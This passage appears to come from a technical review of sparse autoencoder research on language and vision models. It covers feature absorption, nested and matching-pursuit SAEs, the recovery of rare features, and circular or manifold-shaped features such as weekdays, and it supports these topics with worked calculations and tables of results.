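They then made one of the rare features, the child, fire only when the common feature, the parent, did. The child's overall rate stayed at 5%, so it fired a fifth of the times its parent did. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. The parent's latent also kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component along the child's direction, so the latent did not fire when the child did. The child's latent fired at the right times, but its decoder direction was the sum of the parent and child directions.

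### Why the loss favours absorption

Let $p$ and $c$ be the planted directions of the parent and child. The absorbed dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. On a sample with both features, the activation is $p + c$. The planted dictionary rebuilds it from two latents with a value of 1 each, while the absorbed dictionary uses one latent with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

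| Sample | Share of samples | Planted: latents firing | Planted: sum of values | Absorbed: latents firing | Absorbed: sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct every sample perfectly, so even a tiny penalty decides between them. The L1 coefficient in this experiment was only 0.00003.

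An ordinary encoder can produce the absorbed code. The parent's latent takes the dot product of the activation with $p - c$, which is 1 for $p$ and 0 for $p + c$. The child's latent uses $\sqrt{2}\,c$ instead, which gives 0 for $p$ and 1.41 for $p + c$.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that partial steps towards absorption pay off. They let the child's latent point along $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Their proof lets this direction grow longer as $\delta$ rises, which exaggerates the saving, but the conclusion survives if its length stays at 1. The latent values on a joint sample then add up to

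$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Training can therefore slide from the planted dictionary to the absorbed one without the loss ever rising.

The absorbed dictionary has an MMCS and an MCC of 0.85 over the two features. The parent scores 1 even though its latent misses every sample that contains the child, and the child scores only 0.71 with a latent that detects it perfectly. The missed samples lower the parent latent's recall to 0.8 and its F1 to 0.89. But the child's latent is equally close to both planted directions, and if the software matches it with the parent, its F1 is 0.33 instead of 1.

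Whether the SAE has made a mistake depends on what the latents are for. The child never appears alone, so every nonzero sample is either $p$ or $p + c$, and a dictionary of those two directions can describe each sample with a single active latent. But this dictionary can mislead someone interpreting the parent's latent. That latent fires only on samples that contain the parent, so the obvious label is "dog", and those samples don't show that it fails to fire on golden retrievers.

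### Partial absorption

Real features probably vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's magnitude, the child's latent absorbed most but not all of the parent's direction. With both magnitudes at 1, the child's latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent's latent 0.22. These values fit a child's latent along $c + 0.78p$, with the parent's latent adding the remaining $0.22p$. When the parent's magnitude fell to 0.75, the child's latent already contributed more of the parent's direction than was needed, and the parent's latent did not activate.

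Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another version, 5% of the child's firings came without the parent. The latent values on joint samples were 1.05 for the child and 0.67 for the parent, which fit a child's latent along $c + p/3$. When the child fires alone, this latent wrongly adds some of the parent. That error grows with the square of the absorbed share, while the reduction in the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the share, so a little absorption always lowers the total loss under an L1 penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post on these experiments, likewise reports that the effect depends on the strength of the penalty. Absorption would barely change recovery scores, because the child's latent still has a cosine of 0.95 with $c$.

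Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE allowed an average of two latents per sample. The data had 12 perpendicular features, including one parent and one child. Their firing probabilities give a true L0 of 2.14, so the planted code slightly exceeds the two-latent budget, while the absorbed code needs only 1.90 latents and fits. With a slightly larger budget, both codes would reconstruct the data perfectly and have the same loss, so this experiment doesn't show that BatchTopK SAEs absorb features at every L0.

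### First letters in a language model

Spelling is a hierarchy that anyone can verify, since the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from the activations) to find the direction for each first letter in Gemma-2-2B. They compared these directions with the latents of Gemma Scope, a set of public SAEs from Google DeepMind.

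In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine with the S direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

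Every SAE tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

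Absorption requires the parent's encoder and decoder to differ, because only the encoder contains the negative component of the child. An SAE with tied weights uses the same directions for both, so they can't differ in this way. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights solved the problem in its toy data. But the follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, found that tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it. Tying also failed in toy data when the SAE had fewer latents than there were features, as SAEs on language models probably do.

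### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead changed the loss so that general latents have to be useful without the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and makes several reconstructions of each activation, using only the first $m$ latents for each. Leaving out the sparsity term, its loss is the sum of their errors:

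$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. If the parent's latent does not fire on a joint sample, a prefix that includes this latent but not the child's reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the latent fires, only $c$ is missing and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this prefix's error on every joint sample, which is far more than it takes off the penalty when the penalty is small.

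Bussmann and colleagues planted a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions and gave each SAE 20 latents. The Matryoshka loss used ten prefix lengths, drawn at random for each batch. In the standard SAE, a parent feature's latent stopped firing when one of its child features was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the planted features with only small overlaps. Because every feature had a fixed strength, the data alone did not favor the planted dictionary over the absorbed one. The Matryoshka loss favored the planted dictionary because it builds in the assumption that general features should have their own latents.

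The results on Gemma-2-2B were in the same direction. An SAE with 65,536 latents, five nested sizes and an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

The drawback is that each small prefix is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. To estimate the size of the effect for the parent and child above, suppose that the parent's latent points along $p + \varepsilon c$ and has a value of 1 whenever the parent fires. A prefix with only this latent has the lowest error at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as a single-latent SAE does. The full dictionary has the lowest error at $\varepsilon = 0$, because it has a separate latent for the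 child. If the two errors count equally, the best compromise is about $\varepsilon = 0.11$. The parent's latent then fires when it should, but it contains a little of the child. Chanin and colleagues improved the latents by adjusting how much each prefix counts, but some absorption and some hedging remained.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, a simpler version of the greedy method in the K-SVD test. Their MP-SAE encodes an activation as follows:

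1. Take the whole activation as the residual, the part that still needs explaining.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Add that inner product to the latent's value, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough or a set number of steps is complete.

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used. Two steps can therefore exactly reconstruct a varying mixture of two latents only if the latents' directions are perpendicular. The procedure suits hierarchies in which parents are perpendicular to their children, a pattern that Costa and colleagues take from earlier work on language models. Siblings, such as two breeds of dog, need not be perpendicular to each other.

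Costa and colleagues planted 11 parent features in 20 dimensions, and three of the parents have three children each. Exactly one parent fires on each sample, and one of its children also fires on 36% of samples, so the true L0 averages 1.36. The magnitudes vary around 1.5. Across versions of the data, they raised the cosine between siblings from 0 to 0.9.

L1 and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the overlap between sibling features, but the latents for child features absorbed their parents' directions. When the siblings were perpendicular, the parents' latents still fired on the right samples but too weakly, so F1 would not have revealed the failure.

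Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption, though some runs failed. Sibling latents also had negative cosines with one another, which hedging would explain. In this data, each child accompanies its parent a fifth of the time, so a parent's latent trained alone would contain 0.2 of each of its three children. When one child fires, its latent has to cancel the 0.2 of each of the other two. If nothing else corrected the parent's latent, this would give sibling latents a cosine of about −0.39.

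The MP-SAE recovered the planted dictionary exactly when siblings were perpendicular. At a sibling cosine of 0.3, it still recovered both the separation between parents and children and the overlap between siblings. At 0.6 its solution was a compromise between the two, and at 0.9 it preserved the separation but distorted the overlap.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing latents in sequence. The MP-SAE had tied weights, which were enough to prevent absorption in the smaller toy model, while the other SAEs had separate encoders. It also had no sparsity target. It kept adding latents until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing, so using one latent where the planted code uses two had no advantage. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for data with this kind of structure, not as a better SAE in general. Their test and the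 Matryoshka test both had as many dimensions as features, so neither required superposition. On SynthSAEBench's much more crowded data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MP-SAEs used the overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

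## Features with very unequal frequencies

A child feature cannot fire more often than its parent, so a hierarchy already makes some features rarer than others. In real text the differences are probably much larger, since some concepts appear in almost every paragraph and others in one document out of thousands. Korznikov and colleagues tested how such differences affect recovery by planting 3,200 features twice, once with equal frequencies and once with very unequal ones. Three of the four SAE designs they trained missed most of the features in both versions.

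### Two versions of the data

Both versions use the crowded set-up described earlier, with 100 dimensions and about 20 independent features firing on each sample. In the first, every feature fires on one sample in 160. In the second, each feature's probability of firing is drawn log-uniformly between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so the exponent is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-5.5$ and $-1.2$. When the features are ranked from most to least frequent, the probability drops tenfold about every 744 places. The middle feature fires on one sample in 2,200 and the rarest on one in 316,000.

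The four designs were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a Matryoshka SAE built on BatchTopK, all with the correct width and target L0. In the table, a feature counts as recovered at a cosine of 0.8 or more, which random directions in 100 dimensions almost never reach.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | Share of all firings that come from recovered features (unequal data) |
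|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features (0.1%) | 297 features (9%) | 60% |
| JumpReLU | 3 features (0.1%) | 225 features (7%) | 50% |
| Matryoshka | 1 feature (0.03%) | 7–9% | at most 60% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that each SAE found the most frequent features first, which is roughly what Korznikov and colleagues observed. The Matryoshka SAE was a partial exception, because it found slightly more features of intermediate frequency and missed some of the most frequent ones.

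BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance on the equal data and 71% on the unequal data. They had found few features in either case, which cannot be inferred from these percentages.

### What the common features account for

On the unequal data, part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery is simple arithmetic. The probabilities span 4.3 factors of ten, so the most frequent share $q$ of the features accounts for about this share of all firings:

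$$1 - 10^{-4.3\,q}$$

The most frequent 9% of features account for 59% of firings, while the less frequent half account for only 0.7%. If all magnitudes are equal, each firing adds about the same amount of variance, so a dictionary containing only the top 9% of features could explain roughly 59% of the variance. A correct latent for the most frequent feature lowers the squared error by as much as correct latents for 20,000 features as rare as the rarest one.

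This explains TopK's result well, but not BatchTopK's. The 57% of features TopK missed account for about 1.4% of firings, so finding all of them would raise explained variance by at most 0.014. The features BatchTopK missed account for 40% of firings, or about eight of the 20 firings in an average sample, so correct latents for them could have reduced the error considerably.

The results on both versions of the data are consistent with each SAE recovering only features that fire more often than some cutoff. If BatchTopK recovers features in order of frequency, the last of its 297 fires on about one sample in 40. Every feature in the equal data fires on one sample in 160, so all of them fall below that cutoff. TopK's cutoff, calculated the same way, is about one sample in 1,100, and every feature in the equal data is well above it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the term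 prefix recovery for this kind of result, in which an SAE finds the top of a ranked list of features and misses the rest. This pattern doesn't explain why TopK's cutoff is so much lower than BatchTopK's.

A shortage of data may explain some of the misses. Korznikov and colleagues don't say how many synthetic samples they trained on, and in a million samples the rarest feature would fire only about three times. But a shortage can't be the main problem for BatchTopK, because TopK found nearly all the features that fire on one sample in 160.

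### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

The result on the equal-frequency data is more puzzling. The three features that BatchTopK recovered account for 0.1% of firings, yet the SAE explained two thirds of the variance.

A rough calculation suggests that even untrained, random directions can explain most of the variance in such a crowded space. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, the chance level worked out earlier. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes $0.35^2$, or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time on what remains, leaves $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. The later matches would be somewhat worse than the first, so a fairer estimate is that 20 well-chosen random directions explain around 90% of the variance.

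An SAE's encoder chooses all its latents in one pass and can't search like this, so its score is lower. Still, 0.67 is less than a greedy search could get from a dictionary that had learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the training loss rewards any sparse code that rebuilds the input, whether or not its directions are the planted ones.

### TopK's advantage

TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit on latents applies to each sample or to a whole batch, so the gap between 99.9% and 0.1% is surprising. It also surprised Korznikov and colleagues, who suggest that TopK's simpler activation rule, with its hard limit of 20 latents on every sample, may be more stable.

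They report no experiment that tests this explanation. It isn't obvious why the constraint should help, because the number of features that fire varies from sample to sample, mostly between about 15 and 25, and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, can't follow that variation. Training BatchTopK with different batch sizes could test the explanation. With one sample per batch, it applies the same rule as TopK. If recovery fell steadily as the batch grew, the limit on each sample would be responsible.

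The TopK result also changed how the paper describes its main finding. In the abstract of the February 2026 preprint, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs recover only 9% of true features, and they covered TopK in an appendix. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they limited the claim to three of the four designs. The new claim is much weaker because it attributes the failure to particular designs rather than to SAEs in general.

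### Whether the data is too crowded

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are probably correlated, and argue that adding correlations is unlikely to help SAEs that already fail on independent features. But independence is the only thing that clearly makes their data easier than a real network's activations. The data may also be harder in one way, because 20 features firing at once in 100 dimensions interfere heavily with one another.

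Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a way to check. Someone who already knows the planted directions can in principle work out which $k$ of $m$ features fired on a sample if the number of dimensions is at least some constant times $k \ln(m/k)$. The table uses 2 for the constant as a rule of thumb.

| Data | $m$ | $k$ | Dimensions available | Dimensions needed, $2k \ln(m/k)$ | Correct among the $k$ highest readings |
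|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 | 7 of 20 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 420 | 30 of 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B SAE, L0 of 80 | 73,728 | 80 | 2,304 | 1,090 | 75 of 80 |
| Gemma-2-2B SAE, L0 of 320 | 73,728 | 320 | 2,304 | 3,480 | 143 of 320 |

The last two columns are calculations, not findings from any of these studies. The final column is for a simpler method, which takes the dot product of the activation with each feature's planted direction and picks the $k$ features with the highest values. It assumes random directions, independent features and magnitudes of 1. The dot product is then about 1 for an active feature and about 0 for an inactive one, each give or take $\sqrt{k/D}$. For the two Gemma rows, the calculation treats an SAE's latents as the model's true features, which are unknown.

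These figures partly support the objection. The synthetic data has half the dimensions the rule requires, while SynthSAEBench and the sparser Gemma SAE have about twice as many as required. In the synthetic data, 13 of the 20 highest readings would belong to silent features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds, in theory and in synthetic tests, that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

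However, the size of the shortfall depends on the constant. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that its exact value is not known in general, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) draws the boundary at a constant of 1. With that constant, the synthetic data would need about 102 dimensions, only slightly more than the 100 it has. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log m$ is enough even for linear readings of a typical input, but the constant in that result depends on the tolerated error.

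Whether the synthetic data is unusually crowded also depends on how many features fire at once in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues trained their Gemma SAEs at five values of L0 between 80 and 320. At the two highest, 225 and 320, the rule requires more dimensions than Gemma has. If several hundred features do fire on each token, the synthetic data is not unusually crowded.

TopK's near-perfect recovery is the strongest evidence against the objection. It shows that the equal data contains enough information to find almost every planted direction, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs missed them. This is consistent with the rule of thumb, which concerns decoding a single sample with a known dictionary, whereas learning a direction uses many samples. Suppose a latent points along a planted feature and fires when its reading is among the 20 highest. By the estimate in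 the table, the feature is present on about a third of the samples where the latent fires, compared with 0.6% of all samples. Over thousands of firings, the other features largely average out.

For the same reason, TopK's 99.9% may be weak evidence that its latents fire at the right times. Korznikov and colleagues scored only directions on this data. If the estimate is close to right, most firings of even a perfectly aligned latent would be false positives.

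### Results on less crowded data

Training the same designs on data with more room tests the objection better. Korznikov and colleagues did this with SynthSAEBench, which also has correlated and hierarchical features. Its frequencies are less extreme, with firing probabilities from 0.0005 to 0.4 in the configuration that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published. That is an 800-fold range, compared with 20,000-fold in the unequal data.

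| SAE | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | MMCS, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The other three designs score above chance here (about 0.15 for a dictionary of 16,384 random directions) but still far below TopK. Extra room therefore doesn't remove the problem. The comparison is incomplete, though, because neither setting matches the true L0 of about 34. At an L0 of 20, some mixing of correlated features is expected with any design.

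TopK has the best recovery on the more complicated synthetic data as well as on the toy data. This fits poorly with Korznikov and colleagues' view that its success on the toy data is an artifact of the simplified setting, which they base on the finding that TopK SAEs with frozen random weights did about as well as trained ones on a language model.

In this table, explained variance is a fair guide to recovery when comparing designs at the same L0. At an L0 of 20, explained variance and MMCS rank the designs in the same order. At 100 the order is almost the same, with BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly tied on both measures. The absolute value is misleading, because a seemingly high explained variance of 0.89 accompanies an MMCS of about 0.5. Four designs are too few to establish a rule, and the earlier experiments with too low an L0 showed that a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the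 correct one.

TopK did worse in the closest thing to a replication. Choi and colleagues' TopK SAE barely beat chance on data with 16 planted features per dimension, half the ratio that Korznikov and colleagues used. The two studies also differ in other ways, so their results don't conflict directly. But the results make it unsafe to conclude that TopK solves the problem, and its 99.9% may depend on details of the smaller set-up.

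### Reaching the rare features

Better training seems able to recover some of the missing features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) again uses data with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, and its SAEs have the same number of latents as features. The study divides the features into five equal groups by frequency and counts how many in each group have a latent with a cosine above 0.8. It then adds two common remedies for latents that have stopped firing. Resampling restarts these latents with new weights, much as Aharon and colleagues replaced rarely used atoms in K-SVD. An auxiliary loss trains the inactive latents, usually to reconstruct the part of the activation that the other latents missed.

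Both remedies substantially improved recovery, including of the rarest features, but the study's own method, BeFOND, still found more features in every frequency group. The breakdown by frequency comes from a single random seed. The methods also had different target sparsities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training choice. It does show that an SAE's failure to find rare features isn't determined by the data alone.

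Making the SAE wider is the other obvious remedy, but the extra latents may go to common features instead. This shouldn't happen when every feature is a single direction, because one latent then represents it fully. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models features that keep benefiting from more latents. Frequency falls with a feature's rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents discovers grows only as

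$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the number of latents adds about 68% more features, and the remaining latents represent the common features more finely.

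## Features that are not single directions

The days of the week are the best-known example of a feature that a single direction can't represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two openly available language models, represent the days as points around a circle, in calendar order. Months form a similar circle. Researchers can't test how an SAE handles such features using data built only from single directions, so several groups have planted circles, clusters and surfaces instead.

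### The evidence for circles

A feature that takes up two dimensions isn't necessarily two-dimensional. Latitude and longitude need two numbers, but if they vary independently, they are just two ordinary features. A set of dog breeds with a direction each spans many dimensions, but only one breed is present at a time. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it in either of these ways. They use two measures:

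- The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, meaning how much one reveals about the other, at whichever rotation makes it lowest. Independent coordinates score zero.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band across the plane. A high share suggests that one coordinate is often switched off.

A circle passes both tests. However the circle is rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to at most two values, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

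Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two measures combined. They found few other interpretable groups, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their search was too weak.

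They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. The researchers then changed the day's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, so a circle is not by itself evidence that a model calculates with it.

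### A ring or seven points

If the circle is a continuous scale, positions between Monday and Tuesday should represent times such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late" moved a day's position towards the next day and "very early" moved it towards the previous day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that it represents time. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters after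 the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

Whether an SAE with one latent per day has recovered the weekday feature depends on the feature's shape. If the feature is seven separate points, the SAE has recovered it, but if it is a continuous ring, the seven latents divide it arbitrarily. Weekdays are themselves discrete, however, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

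### Tiling a planted circle

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1, which is continuous by construction. (A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a feature's values lie.) With more latents, the SAEs tiled the circle, each latent firing on a shorter arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until dozens of them covered the circle.

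Suppose that n latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle. The angle from a random point to the nearest latent is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to π/n, so the average best cosine is

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/n} \cos\theta \; d\theta = \frac{\sin(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The table adds two similar calculations.

| Latents n | Average best cosine | Variance explained if one latent fires | Lowest sum of latent values for exact reconstruction |
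|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 82% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.974 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.997 | 99% | 1.01 |

The last column shows why an L1 penalty encourages tiling. Two neighbouring latents can rebuild any point between them, and the closer together they are, the smaller the sum of their values needs to be. That sum can't fall below 1, the length of the activation, so most of the reduction comes from the first few latents added.

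The average best cosine is the MMCS that an experimenter would get by treating random points on the circle as planted features. With eight latents it is 0.974, which would normally mean almost perfect recovery, yet none of the eight is the feature. The score does show that the latents lie close to the circle, since random directions in a high-dimensional space would score far lower. But it also rises with every extra latent, so an SAE can score higher by cutting the circle into more pieces. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can rebuild every point exactly but score only 0.90.

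A circle has no preferred axes, so using the two axes as the planted directions doesn't solve the problem. An SAE whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees from the experimenter's would score 0.71 even though it had found exactly the right plane. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this freedom to choose axes partly explains why SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents.

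### What tiling costs

The scaling study also simulated how far tiling can crowd out rare features. The simulated SAE had 100 million latents. The most common feature in the data was a manifold, and every other feature needed just one latent. When adding latents to the manifold kept bringing small improvements, the SAE found only 3 million features and used nearly all its other latents on the manifold.

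For some planted shapes, the loss does keep falling as more latents are added. With hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, it fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ and was still falling at 10,000 latents. If every feature behaved like this and α were 0.5 in the scaling formula given earlier, using ten times as many latents would recover only about five times as many features.

These spheres, like the circle, had a fixed radius. When the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of an axis. Circular features in real models also seem to vary in radius. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the radius changes with the strength of the weekday feature, so the shape is more like a cone. The scaling study calls this variation probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling in practice.

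The shape of the region where a latent fires may explain the difference. In two dimensions, a ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a straight line. On a circle of fixed radius, the line can cut off an arc as short as needed. When the radius varies, the same line excludes points in the right direction that are close to the origin and includes distant points on either side of that direction. JumpReLU latents have the same limitation, and those SAEs also stopped at about two latents per dimension. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if its activation is among the k largest, so the latents might tile the plane in narrow wedges, but the study covers only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

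In language models, tiling should leave many latents with a near-identical neighbour. Some Gemma Scope SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the SAE the researchers inspected, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against fine tiling in these SAEs, but not against coarser tiling, because neighbouring latents can then have much lower cosines, such as 0.71 in the eight-latent example.

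### Clusters of different shapes and sizes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) tested the straight-line limitation by planting clusters of points in two dimensions. A line could isolate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. The paper scored each latent by its F1 as a detector of a cluster, which doesn't require the cluster to have a direction.

The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a non-separable one. A latent scores 0.5 if, for example, it fires on the whole cluster and on twice as many samples from other clusters. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both clusters.

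A second dataset had five clusters in 128 dimensions. Each cluster varied equally in all directions within its own subspace, of 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. A k that suits the largest cluster is therefore about 20 times too large for the smallest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents on the larger clusters, and at most settings they explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

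Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both kinds of data. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point instead of a direction. The encoder measures the activation's distance to every prototype and converts the distances into latent values that add up to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both the separable and the non-separable cluster.

That success depends on each sample belonging to exactly one cluster. In the usual recipe, a sample is a sum of several features, and Bhalla and colleagues prove that prototypes can't separate such a sum into its parts. Each prototype has to represent one combination of features. If two circles always occur together and each needs eight prototypes, their combinations need 64, whereas 16 decoder directions would be enough. Bhalla and colleagues also trained SpaDE on Llama-3.1-8B, where it explained about 62%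 of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the direction-based SAEs.

### Scoring a subspace or a coordinate

Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 curved features in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. The features were six versions each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. Each sample was the sum of points from a few shapes, plus noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on these samples.

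The researchers scored recovery by how well a small group of latents could rebuild one planted shape. The group could have only as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle. They call the share of variance that the group explains its restricted R². This score peaked when about four latents fired per sample. When fewer fired, the same latents represented unrelated shapes. When more fired, many of the latents firing for each point were redundant and no small group was enough to rebuild the shape, a problem they call dilution.

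This score is perfect for any pair of axes in the right plane, but much lower when latents tile the feature. If eight latents tile a circle and one fires at a time, the best two cover a quarter of the points and have a restricted R² of about 0.24. A purely geometric score, such as the angle between the planted plane and the plane through those two latents, would still be perfect. Together, the two kinds of score can distinguish a compact dictionary from a tiled one. Neither depends on the feature's shape, since a circle and a filled disc can lie in the same plane.

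A test can also score how well the latents recover position along the curve. For a circle, the experimenter could fit a linear map from the latent values to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and measure the error in the angle θ on new samples. Eight tiling latents that fire one at a time determine the angle only to within 22.5 degrees, with an average error of about 11 degrees. Unlike cosine similarity, this score also depends on the encoder. However, a flexible enough map could recover the angle from the original activation without any SAE, so the map has to be simple and limited to a few latents.

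Bhalla and colleagues found some evidence that positions are more stable than latents. Different SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B had poorly matching decoder directions, but their latent values agreed strongly on points from the same manifold.

On a real network, researchers also have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, which can fail to group two perpendicular axes of one circle because their cosine is zero. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. On the planted data, the model's groups matched the planted shapes. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also separated latents for colours, days and temperature better than cosine similarity did, although that comparison used only three latents per category.

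### Sums of convex regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proposes a different picture of activations, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. A concept is a convex region, meaning that any point between two points of the region also belongs to it. The region's corners are its archetypes $a_{ij}$, and an activation adds one point from each of a few regions:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \lambda_{ij} = 1$$

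Here S is the small set of active regions. The set of all such sums of points from given regions is their Minkowski sum.

The proposal is based partly on how transformers work. An attention head, the part that gathers information from other positions in the input, outputs a weighted average of vectors. The weights are positive and add to 1, so the output lies in the convex region between those vectors. A layer then adds the outputs of several heads. The proposal also draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as convex regions of a space of qualities.

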